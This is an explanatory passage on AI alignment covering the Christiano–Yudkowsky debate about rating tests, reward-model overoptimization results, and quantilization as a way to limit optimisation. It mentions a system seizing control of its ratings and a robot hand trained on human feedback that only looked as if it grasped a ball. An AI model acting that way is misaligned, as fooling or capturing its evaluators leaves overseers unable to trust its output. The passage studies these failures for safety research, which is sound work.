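Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher, replied to Arbital that when people teach a system what a burrito is, they might be hoping that it extends the concept to new cases as they intended, or they might be defining a burrito as whatever would pass a test they can run. With such a test, the system only has to predict the result, and people can run the test to correct its predictions.

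Christiano considered the first hope unrealistic. He saw little need to build in a conservative boundary if the test was good enough, because a system rewarded for passing it would learn for itself to make things that were definitely burritos. Yudkowsky thought it would be much simpler to generalise narrowly from sample burritos than to define an ideal test, which would have to detect every poison. He also asked whether the system might seize control of the ratings or use a poison the test's designers didn't know about.

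Christiano replied that much depends on how powerful the judge has to be. If people check only 1 percent of the burritos, they can use 50 times as many resources to judge each of those as to make it, and total resource use rises by only half. That would be practical if the judge needs to be only modestly more powerful than the system. He thought this was probably true but wasn't certain, and he said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a way for the judge to win.

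The experiments with gold reward models cover only part of this disagreement. The gold model is the test, and the other reward models learn to predict its results, so falling gold scores reveal errors in those predictions but not in the test itself. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The hand passed the test people were running but didn't do what they wanted.

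### Searching less hard

Engineers can also limit the search instead of improving the category. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's method of *quantilization*. The system starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from, say, the top 10 percent instead of taking the best one.

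If the system picks from the top fraction $q$, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. For costs that are never negative, it follows that

$$\text{expected cost} \le \frac{1}{q}\times \text{expected cost of an ordinary action}$$

With $q = 0.1$, the expected harm is at most ten times its ordinary level, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The table applies this bound to the original example, where the wrongly accepted cases have the highest scores.

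| How the program chooses | Chance of a wrong case |
|---|---|
| Highest score among 1,000 candidates | 63% |
| Highest score among 5,000 candidates | over 99% |
| At random from the top 1% of all candidates | 10% |
| At random from the top 10% of all candidates | 1% |

The protection weakens as a system makes more choices. If each choice has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, 100 independent choices have a 63 percent chance of including at least one wrong case. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

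Another objection is that weaker optimisation reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that it would restrict everything an agent does, including its useful planning, and probably wouldn't be worth the loss. Gao and colleagues found something similar when they used reinforcement learning to train language models against a reward model. A penalty for departing from the original model had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

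More selective limits may have smaller drawbacks. Gui and colleagues used correctly labelled answers to find where a reward model's top scores were unreliable, and reduced $n$ only there. On the six combinations with unreliable top scores, this raised accuracy by about 9 points on questions they hadn't used to set the limit. The method requires labelled answers for each kind of task, and it can detect only faults that appear among those answers.

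Quantilization also needs a trustworthy distribution to start from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares such a distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely to be safe, and raises the question of where the distribution would come from. Records of human behavior may provide one for cooking burritos, where most ordinary actions are harmless. They help much less with a task nobody has done before. And if a tenth of the ordinary actions are harmful, picking from the top tenth does not guarantee safety.
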